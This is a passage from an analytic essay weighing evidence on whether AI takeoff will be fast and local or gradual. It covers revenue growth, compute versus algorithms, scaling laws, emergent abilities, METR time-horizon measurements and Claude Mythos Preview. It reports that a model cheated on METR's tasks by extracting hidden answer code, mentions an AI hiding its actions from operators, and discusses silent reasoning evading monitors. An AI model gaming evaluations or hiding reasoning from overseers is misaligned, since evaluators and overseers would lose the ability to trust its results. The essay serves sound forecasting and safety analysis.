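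In 2025, Yudkowsky conceded that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently "village idiot" level to apparently Einstein level. This supports Christiano's prediction that AI would pass slowly through the human range, at least so far.

### What has happened to the economy?

World output has not come close to doubling over any four-year interval since 2018. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. He left out Google's Gemini, whose revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to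 fourfold. Todd thought Anthropic's growth might slow once it had no more market share to take from OpenAI. Revenue has still grown considerably faster than the yearly doubling Christiano guessed for Codex, though his guess was about coding assistants alone.

If AI revenue grew too fast, Christiano's test would count against his view, even though fast growth seems to support it. A calculation in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work and that its output triples every year. The economy then first doubles in a single year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the preceding four years, AI goes from almost nothing to 100% of human output. With some ordinary growth in human output, the economy more than doubles in that time, which barely satisfies Christiano's test.

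The same model gives a different answer at higher rates. Let human output be 1 and AI output be *a*, growing *k*-fold a year. The economy first doubles within a year when

1 + *ka* = 2(1 + *a*), so *a* = 1/(*k* − 2).

At threefold growth, *a* is 1, as before. At fivefold growth it is only a third, and at tenfold growth an eighth, so the economy would have grown by only about that much beforehand, apart from ordinary growth, and takeoff would count as fast. AI revenue has lately been growing faster than the threshold rate. This is not a forecast, because revenue is a poor substitute for output and industries usually grow more slowly as they get larger. But many competing companies could all release products and grow very quickly, and the resulting takeoff could still count as fast by Christiano's own test.

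Some forecasters see rapid progress as evidence for fast takeoff, because the sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time weaker systems have to spread through the economy and double it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who took part in the discussion of the 2021 exchange, put the probability of fast takeoff at about 70% under an intuitive definition and about 85% under the doubling test. Others object to measuring takeoff by economic output at all, since people might lose control of the future before AI measurably raises growth.

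A participant in the 2025 discussion with Yudkowsky argued that takeoff in Christiano's sense might not have started, since nobody had yet seen world output double in four years, or even seen AI affect it much. In that case, the record since 2018 could hardly show that takeoff was slow. Another participant thought takeoff had started, but under conditions nobody had modeled, with AI speeding up programming and mathematics while still lacking some human abilities. The first replied that if so, it was a fast takeoff by Christiano's standard, because the world was plainly not transformed yet.

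The evidence on the fourth claim is mixed so far. Economic output has changed little, as the local view predicted. But customers are spending large and rapidly growing sums on weaker AI, which is at least the beginning of the conspicuous run-up Christiano expected.

### Does revenue already count against fast takeoff?

In 2023 Christiano argued that his own view, slow takeoff, implied that general AI systems would be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. The fast-takeoff view implied a smaller figure but didn't specify it. He supposed that it could be anywhere from $10 million, for ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, a little less than slow takeoff implied. He gave each of the six factors of ten in this range the same probability.

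He guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, two factors of ten above the bottom of the range. That ruled out the third of fast-takeoff scenarios in which the break came at lower revenue, but no slow-takeoff scenarios. The odds should therefore shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2, so someone who began at 50% for fast takeoff should move to 40%. At $100 billion a year, two-thirds of the fast-takeoff scenarios would have failed, and the same person should be at 25%.

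Christiano thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion in two or three years, if not sooner. If his figure for 2023 was about right, Todd's growth rates for 2024 and 2025 would bring revenue to roughly $15 billion. Another year at the early-2026 growth rate would take it past $100 billion.

Steven Byrnes, who also defended some of MIRI's early strategy against Wei Dai, rejected the method in the comments. He expected a fast takeoff but thought language models were not early versions of the kind of AI that would produce it, so his belief in fast takeoff implied nothing about their revenue. Similarly, conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, but nobody would conclude that it makes every half-life equally likely. Byrnes added that revenue of a billion dollars a year had never been in doubt, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion and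 people had known for decades that software could do some of its work. Only the much larger sums expected under slow takeoff were controversial, and those had not arrived.

Christiano answered that Byrnes could not have a view about takeoff speed without also predicting that other kinds of AI would fail to transform the world first. He argued that Byrnes therefore had to expect their impact to level off somewhere, and asked why $10 trillion a year would be impossible if $1 trillion was possible. Byrnes suggested that language models might become about as important as the internet or the printing press and then level off. He also agreed that anyone surprised by what language models could do, himself included, had to revise their beliefs, but he didn't think the revenue figure added much.

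Byrnes later developed his position in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects somebody to discover a fairly simple core of intelligence, far more powerful than language models, and then reach superintelligence with very little further research. He thinks this would probably cause an extremely sharp and local takeoff, even without recursive self-improvement. He guessed that this kind of AI was 5 to 25 years away.

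His reply to Christiano is consistent, but it reconciles local takeoff with the evidence of the language-model years by adding a prediction that language models will level off before they transform the world. That prediction becomes harder to defend each time the models become more capable or people pay more for them.

### How much the evidence should change anyone's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose someone starts out undecided, with a probability of 50% for local takeoff and 50% for gradual takeoff. The evidence is several years of growing revenue from many companies' AI systems, with no sudden break. The new probability of local takeoff is

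P(local | evidence) = 0.5 × P(evidence | local) / [0.5 × P(evidence | local) + 0.5 × P(evidence | gradual)].

Suppose the local and gradual views start out equally likely, and this evidence had a probability of 0.8 under the gradual view. If its probability under the local view was 0.2, the probability of local takeoff falls from 50% to 20% (0.10/0.50). If it was 0.7, the probability of local takeoff falls only to about 47% (0.35/0.75). People who agree about what happened can still disagree about whether the local view implied 0.2 or 0.7 beforehand.

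Yudkowsky answered questions about these years in 2021, before he knew how they would go. Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if, ten years later, AI was a pretty big deal but nobody had built anything like superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered, "Mildly but not too surprising". He could imagine a much better Codex by then, and AI companions as a hundred-billion-dollar industry. About 0.7 is therefore a fair reading of the probability he gave to revenue of the size seen so far, and Christiano gave him too little credit in his 2023 calculation.

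The case would be different if an industry that had spent trillions of dollars on research also earned trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky called that combination "pretty darn prohibited" in advance, so if it happens with no sudden break beforehand, the lower number will be fairer.

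## Did powerful AI come from a few insights and little computing power?

The first claim in the local-takeoff premise was that a few insights and modest computing power would be enough to build powerful AI. The evidence so far goes against the part about computing power, because the most capable AI systems have used far more than Yudkowsky thought necessary. Whether a few insights are enough is harder to judge.

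### Why a small team might have been enough

The book by Hanson and Yudkowsky includes their 2011 live debate at Jane Street, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued that the human brain can't be very complicated, since evolution is a simple, slow process and the whole body has only about thirty thousand genes. He compared what cognitive science understood with what it didn't, and guessed that "about ten more insights" were missing. He later said that one or two might be enough for an AI to outcompete everyone else.

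Hanson compared a mind to a city. Somebody could plan a city in the desert with better-placed roads and subways than New York's, but few people would move there, because a city is valuable mostly for its people and the many specific things they do. He thought a mind similarly needs a huge stock of knowledge, routines and strategies. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to understand text could quickly absorb much of that stock from the internet. Language models later did something like this, but only with enormous amounts of computing power.

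Yudkowsky also had reasons to think that one project's gains would stay with that project. Two AIs running the same code may form different internal concepts of an apple when they first see one, which would make it hard to exchange what they later learn about apples. Exchange would be even harder between AIs with different designs. An AI clever enough to adapt another system's improvements to its own code would already be able to do AI research, so Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to have started by then. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they usually do once a technology becomes an industry, which would make sharing easier.

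### The reinvestment argument

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the argument from self-improvement more exact. He returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, where *k* is the number of further neutrons each neutron produces, and used *k* for how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes. Self-improvement fizzles out if *k* is below 1 and leads to an intelligence explosion if *k* is far above 1. He now added a middle case, in which *k* is slightly above 1 and AI grows steadily along with the world economy. This was roughly how he understood Hanson's view.

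The delay before each reinvestment also matters. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories has a long delay, while one that rewrites its own code or rents more computers can reinvest almost at once. Yudkowsky pointed out that an investment returning 100-fold in a year is much worse than one returning 1.001-fold in an hour. Reinvested every hour for a year, the second grows about 6,300-fold (1.001^8760). His argument for a very fast takeoff therefore depends on large gains being available without new hardware.

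His main evidence that such gains exist was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so he attributed most of the difference to better algorithms. He also saw no sign that evolution had needed ten times as long for each further step towards human intelligence, though he admitted this was hard to quantify.

Yudkowsky also argued from the brain's energy use. The brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, a more efficient brain would have shrunk, doing the same work with less energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concluded that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. The same reasoning suggests that better AI algorithms could make developers want more computing power, as happened with language models.

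Yudkowsky took seriously the objection that humans may have surpassed chimpanzees mainly because language let large populations accumulate knowledge, a gain that a species can make only once. He granted that humans had probably crossed some threshold of this kind, but doubted that such a young species had crossed them all. For example, humans still can't copy skills directly from one brain to another or run their minds on more hardware.

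A large *k* alone does not put one project ahead. Yudkowsky argued that the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling away from the rest because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because human genes did not spread to chimpanzees. AI projects could resemble either case. Yudkowsky expected them to behave more like separate species, mainly because he thought the returns would be large enough to turn a seven-day lead into a decisive one. But he took Hanson's picture more seriously because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms.

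### Grading the predictions in 2023

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the blogger 1a3orn asked, for each prediction in the debate, whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years. 1a3orn thought Hanson had done slightly better overall. Several readers disagreed, and their objections matter most for the predictions most closely related to locality.

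**Cyc**, a project led by Douglas Lenat, tried to build an AI by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson thought it promising. Yudkowsky thought that if someone replaced its English words with meaningless labels, almost nothing it "knew" would turn out to be about the real world. 1a3orn scored this as a clear win for Yudkowsky. One reader thought it deserved extra weight, because Hanson's admiration for Cyc suggested that he expected engineers to build each skill separately and would not have expected a simple network trained to predict the next word to do so much.

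**Brain emulation.** AI is now far ahead of the emulations Hanson had slightly favored, but 1a3orn counted this as only a small point for Yudkowsky because both men had been very uncertain. Hanson also found a sudden lead easiest to imagine with emulation. He said in 2011 that an emulation that is almost right doesn't work at all, so the first team to get one working could run many copies if computing was cheap by then, though he thought that combination unlikely.

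**Sharing what AIs have learned.** 1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner on this question. AI designs had converged on neural networks, mostly of one type, the transformer. Developers routinely reused parts of trained networks in new systems, and could sometimes merge two image generators by averaging their weights, the numbers a network learns in training.

Christiano judged that Yudkowsky was right on this item, because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, which he thought would be very surprising on Hanson's view. Another reader pointed out that averaging models works only if they share a starting point and their early training. Others replied that developers can join a vision model to a language model with a small connecting network, or train one model on another's outputs. This item looks closer to a draw than 1a3orn's verdict suggests, because developers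 can transfer much of what a model has learned, but usually by further training rather than by moving the knowledge directly.

**Sharing algorithms.** 1a3orn thinks Hanson was right about this too, since a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. A reader objected that Yudkowsky had meant improvements in how a particular AI thinks, which in a modern system are stored in its weights and are useless to a different model. That may be a fairer reading of Yudkowsky, but most of the improvements that have advanced AI so far were training methods and network designs, which any developer who learns of them can use. If an AI discovered a better training method, other developers could use it too, unless the company that had the AI kept the method secret.

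1a3orn thought Yudkowsky was plainly wrong about computing power, and that this mattered somewhat more than his being right about Cyc. People usually date modern AI from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its main techniques already existed, but its programmers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in training doubled about every six months.

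One reader thought that sending modern research papers back to 2008 would help more than sending modern chips, because most of the delay came from researchers working out what to try. Another noted that a language model can run on a laptop once it has been trained. 1a3orn replied that the laptop models were much weaker than the best ones and couldn't keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind.

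The readers also compared figures for 2012 to 2020. By one measure, algorithms became 44 times as efficient, a larger gain than came from the falling price of computation. But developers also spent far more money, so the total computation in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. The price comparison supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms, but total computation is the better test of whether a team with little money could have kept up.

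**Human-made content.** 1a3orn declined to name a winner. In 2023, Christiano chose Hanson, because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly did not produce new knowledge. The second part of his reason no longer holds, because AI has since proved important new theorems. But language models still begin by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

1a3orn leaned towards Hanson on the number of insights, citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. One reader thought the difference between the two models was mostly computing power, plus at most a couple of real insights. If so, Yudkowsky was roughly right that few insights were needed, because progress came from far more computing power than he had expected.

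Christiano thought it reasonable to postpone judgement on most of these questions, but he was ready to judge two groups of them. He sided with Yudkowsky on short timelines and very general designs, and with Hanson on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. In each case he thought the other man had been "clearly super wrong". The questions on which he sided with Hanson bear more directly on whether a small team could build powerful AI alone.

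### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky claimed some vindication in October 2017, after DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had studied human games and used separate networks to choose moves and judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, learned only by playing against itself, and became superhuman in three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that centuries of human knowledge about Go had turned out to be unnecessary, although on Hanson's view such knowledge was a barrier to rapid progress. He added that DeepMind had pulled ahead without buying specialized components from a large market of other companies, and that in two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing any human, without recursive self-improvement.

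Hanson considered this very weak evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to improve quickly now and then. Simple programs could already sort lists far better than people. He doubted that finding another powerful tool would bring a team close to matching the whole economy.

Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning, because a program can play itself any number of times and every game has a clear winner. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, but replied that humans had needed centuries to learn Go. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game that hides information from the players, learned first from human games. AlphaGo Zero showed that a simple design can make very rapid progress in one field, but it is much weaker evidence about gains across many fields at once.

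Yudkowsky himself gave two possible reasons why nobody else could easily build AlphaGo Zero. Google may have had special chips that others couldn't get, or DeepMind may have had unusual expertise, and both are advantages of a large company.

Yudkowsky later made a similar argument about GPT-3, which he said was simpler and more general than even he had expected in the debate. 1a3orn searched the debate for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalize widely and couldn't find one. Yudkowsky had predicted that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but an AI could do that without having a simple design.

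### How much progress comes from algorithms?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer system needs to match an older one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, looks for models that reach an earlier model's capability with less training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithms have become roughly two to six times as efficient each year.

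If these gains simply multiply, together they are worth 10 to 30 times as much computation every year. Counted in doublings, the share that comes from algorithms is

log *a* / (log *a* + log 5),

where *a* is the yearly gain in efficiency. This is 30% for a twofold gain and 53% for a sixfold gain, so on these figures algorithms and computing power have been of comparable importance.

Other estimates vary widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites gains of about sixfold a year from algorithms, but conservatively puts the combined growth from better chips, higher spending and better algorithms at tenfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold,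 algorithms would account for more than 70% of the doublings.

For the most advanced models, though, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress primarily to computing power, which grew almost 5,000-fold in its data. Better algorithms had their largest effects in less advanced models, where they reduced the computing power needed for existing abilities. These results are compatible with rapid gains in efficiency, because a method can greatly reduce that requirement without being enough to produce new abilities.

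Splitting progress into two shares also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, but at least one very important algorithm, the transformer, helped more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network used for text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly low level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. A change in the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, seemed to help by about the same factor at every scale.

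This is some of the best evidence for the insights part of Yudkowsky's claim, since a single design change made such a large difference. But a team with little computing power would have gotten only a fraction of the benefit, and might not have noticed how important the change was.

Yudkowsky has suggested that AI depends on so much computation because its researchers aren't clever enough to manage with less. That could be true, since the human brain learns from far less text than a language model does, and much more efficient methods may well exist. But his argument in 2008 was about what a human team might build, and human teams did not find those methods. He also described, as possible but less likely, a future in which researchers with only partial insight push an AI up to average human ability, perhaps using huge amounts of hardware, without the AI being able to improve itself. He wrote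 that this outcome would count against him "to some degree", and it describes the early development of language models fairly well.

### From a basement to a large company

The need for computing power makes the "basement" version of local takeoff much less plausible. A small team with a brilliant idea would have to buy, rent or steal a lot of hardware before it could overtake anyone. That would take time and make the team more likely to be noticed, while richer developers would be training larger systems.

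Better algorithms could eventually bring the hardware requirement down again. *The Closing Window* warns that controls on computing power would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If the necessary computation had to fall a millionfold to reach that point, it would take about 12.6 years at a threefold reduction per year, or 3.4 years at a sixtyfold reduction. Even then, large companies could use the same methods on far more hardware, so a person with one chip would not necessarily be ahead of anyone, and their AI might be very dangerous yet unable to outgrow the rest of the world.

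In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined that a takeoff might begin at Google, a hedge fund or a government, and that it might start because somebody rich ran a promising design on an unprecedented amount of hardware. As in 2008, he thought extra computing power alone might push an AI over the threshold. A large company that already owned the hardware could then reinvest its gains without waiting for new chips.

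The need for expensive hardware can even help a leading company stay ahead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that part of the gain in efficiency is proprietary and may spread more slowly than people often assume. If a company secretly found a method that made its chips ten times as effective, a rival with equal hardware would need ten times as many chips to keep up, and nobody can build that many in a few weeks. A method that works better at larger scales, as the transformer did, would most help the company that already had the most chips. How long the advantage would last depends on how quickly rivals can copy the method.

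Yudkowsky also concluded that a careful project trying to reach powerful AI first would need the smartest researchers if algorithms mattered most, or the most computing power if hardware did. MIRI could hope to recruit a few exceptional mathematicians, but it could never have paid for the hardware that the leading AI companies now use.

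## Has the rise in capability been smooth?

Capability has mostly risen gradually so far, as one would expect if the best AI depends on enormous amounts of computing power and companies add that power gradually. On the broadest measures, it has grown exponentially since 2019 and at a faster rate since about 2024, and a few models in 2026 were months ahead of the trend. This is evidence against the second claim in the local-takeoff premise, that capability would jump. But the measurements have become much less reliable for the strongest models, where a jump would matter most.

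### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. They measure its errors by the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave that token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that loss falls as a power of the computing power *C* used in training:

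*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀/*C*)^α, with α ≈ 0.05,

where *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Each further tenfold increase cuts it by another 11%. Some of the trends they found held over a more than ten-million-fold range. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable.

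These laws are regular enough to plan with. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. But the laws relate loss to computation, so they don't fix how fast loss falls over time. Better methods and bigger budgets can both make it fall faster. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. METR calculated this from figures OpenAI published.

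A smooth fall in loss can also produce a sudden rise in a particular ability. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, one mistake spoils the answer, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then solves the problem with probability *p*^30:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

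Someone who checks only the final answers would see almost nothing happen for a long time, and then a rapid improvement.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then scores rose sharply at the version with 13 billion weights. If abilities appear like this, a slightly larger model might suddenly be able to do something dangerous.

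In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they counted how many digits GPT-3 got wrong, its arithmetic improved much more smoothly. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher score.

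Later work supported parts of both views. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even with scores that give partial credit, so the choice of score doesn't explain every case. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that developers can sometimes predict an ability before it appears. The team gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used the results to estimate when it would appear without that training. This worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation as the small ones.

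Even an ability with a sharp threshold in computing power can develop gradually over time. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, an ability that develops over a tenfold increase in computation takes about 1.4 years to develop. Different abilities also appear at different scales, so an average over many of them rises smoothly.

The average is less reassuring if one ability decides the outcome. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide everything from its operators, when its predecessor could hide only 95%. Hiding 95% would have helped the predecessor very little. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that observers could often have seen such a change coming by measuring the right thing, but not that its effects would be gradual.

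### Time horizons from GPT-2 to 2026

Testing for a discontinuity requires a scale that covers weak and strong models alike. The best-known one is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve to the success rate *p* on a task that takes a human time *t*:

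*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; AIs usually finish these tasks several times faster.

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives GPT-2's time horizon as two seconds. The later figures below are METR's own estimates. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported one of them, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

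| Model | Released or announced | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

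From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 21,600-fold in seven years. It doubled every 5.8 months on average, but the doublings have come faster recently. In a January update, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161), and 89 days for models since 2024. METR later corrected a statistical mistake, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the revised figure for the years since 2023 as about 129 days.

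*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, estimated that time horizons grew roughly threefold per year before 2024 and tenfold per year after. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar change in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before that, with growth speeding up in April 2024. The timing roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to work through a problem in writing before answering.

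*METR Time Horizons* treats the faster rate as probably temporary. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but they can't once it takes up much of their computing power. If horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than the old trend predicted. The new method would therefore have brought progress forward by about two years, over a period of two years. This is a change in the rate of growth, and much less than the second claim requires.

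### How far the measurements can be trusted

The confidence intervals for recent models are very wide. In another January note, METR (2026) stressed that its estimate for Opus 4.5, then 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The January update narrowed the interval by adding tasks, but only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had successfully timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

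In March, METR (2026) published an analysis of what else could shift the results. No task was longer than 30 hours, and small groups of tasks had a large effect. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded its public tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks in which a model has to make something work as well as possible, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at.

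Whether a jump looks faster than the trend can depend on which tasks are counted. In the ten weeks from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the gain was a little more than one doubling on all the tasks, which is faster than the trend, but about half a doubling on the private tasks alone, which is slower.

The fitted curve is another source of error. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the curve fall more gradually and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 despite the better results, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon looked like a leap, but its 80% horizon lay almost on the straight line through earlier models.

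By the middle of the year, METR could no longer give a usable time horizon for some models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Because that judgement relied partly on the trend, it can't be used to confirm that the trend continued.

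Unlike most work, these tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times on them know little about the project beforehand. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels. The data are good evidence that capability grew over years and across many models, but since early 2026 they have been too imprecise to rule out a sudden jump equal to several months of progress.

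### Is the growth exponential at all?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that an S-shaped curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential one. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point where growth is fastest, and then levels off. The paper fitted such a curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

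Newer models soon exceeded that curve's limit. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. In mid-2025 the best models had horizons of less than two hours on the data Ge and colleagues used, so their curve implies a limit of under four hours. Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on their paper, reached about 12 hours. Their fit also measured errors in working time, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of working time, so a few recent models influenced the S-curve far more than all the early ones did.

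Their second model treats overall ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the reasoning added to it, each with its own S-curve. They proved that a product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points can grow roughly exponentially for a while, then more slowly, and finally stop. They estimated that improvement in the basic models passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. After that, exponential growth would continue only with another breakthrough. They did not intend this as a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

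If this account is right, we can infer little from a smooth curve about how gradual the underlying discoveries are. The trend could be steady because new methods happened to arrive at the right intervals, and one unusually powerful method could break it. That would make the curve weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than it appears, although reasoning models, the largest change of method so far, only made the curve steeper.

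### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and initially gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that it scored about 161 on the company's own version of the ECI, which uses different benchmarks. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had scored about 153. At the earlier rate of nearly 16 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

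The size of this acceleration depends on where the new trend starts. Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The larger figure is based on the difference between only two models, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

*How good is Mythos?* argues that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend for the industry. Anthropic's chart included only its own models, and a company can improve greatly on its last release while its rivals are improving too. The essay used Epoch's published code to estimate that Mythos Preview would score 160.4 on the public index, one month ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. With a better set of programming problems and a few added benchmarks, the estimate rose to 161.5, or two months ahead. Even this may be slightly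 generous, because the essay dated other models from the day anyone could use them but dated Mythos Preview from its announcement, before it was generally available.

People expected the largest jump in cybersecurity, and estimates of its size differ. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly on building attacks that exploit a known weakness, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?* pooled a different set of tests and found it less than one month ahead, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead.

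One of those tests illustrates the problem with all-or-nothing scores. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. But Opus 4.6 had already reached 28 steps in its best attempt, and GPT-5.5 later completed the attack in two of ten.

The time-horizon estimate doesn't settle whether progress was smooth either. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had kept doubling every 89 days, the best model two months later would have had a horizon of about 19 hours. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was only about one point above the company's old trend, compared with nearly six for Mythos Preview.

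Mythos Preview was probably a real step up for Anthropic and a modest one for the industry. Even on Anthropic's own scale, the gain was about four months more than the trend predicted, which is much smaller than a discontinuity that would leave the other labs behind.

### A larger break in unwritten reasoning

A better candidate for a discontinuity came later in 2026, in what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. Safety researchers follow this ability closely because they can check written reasoning for signs of deception, while silent reasoning is much harder to monitor. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured it on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The paper's median forecast was that the horizon could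 pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

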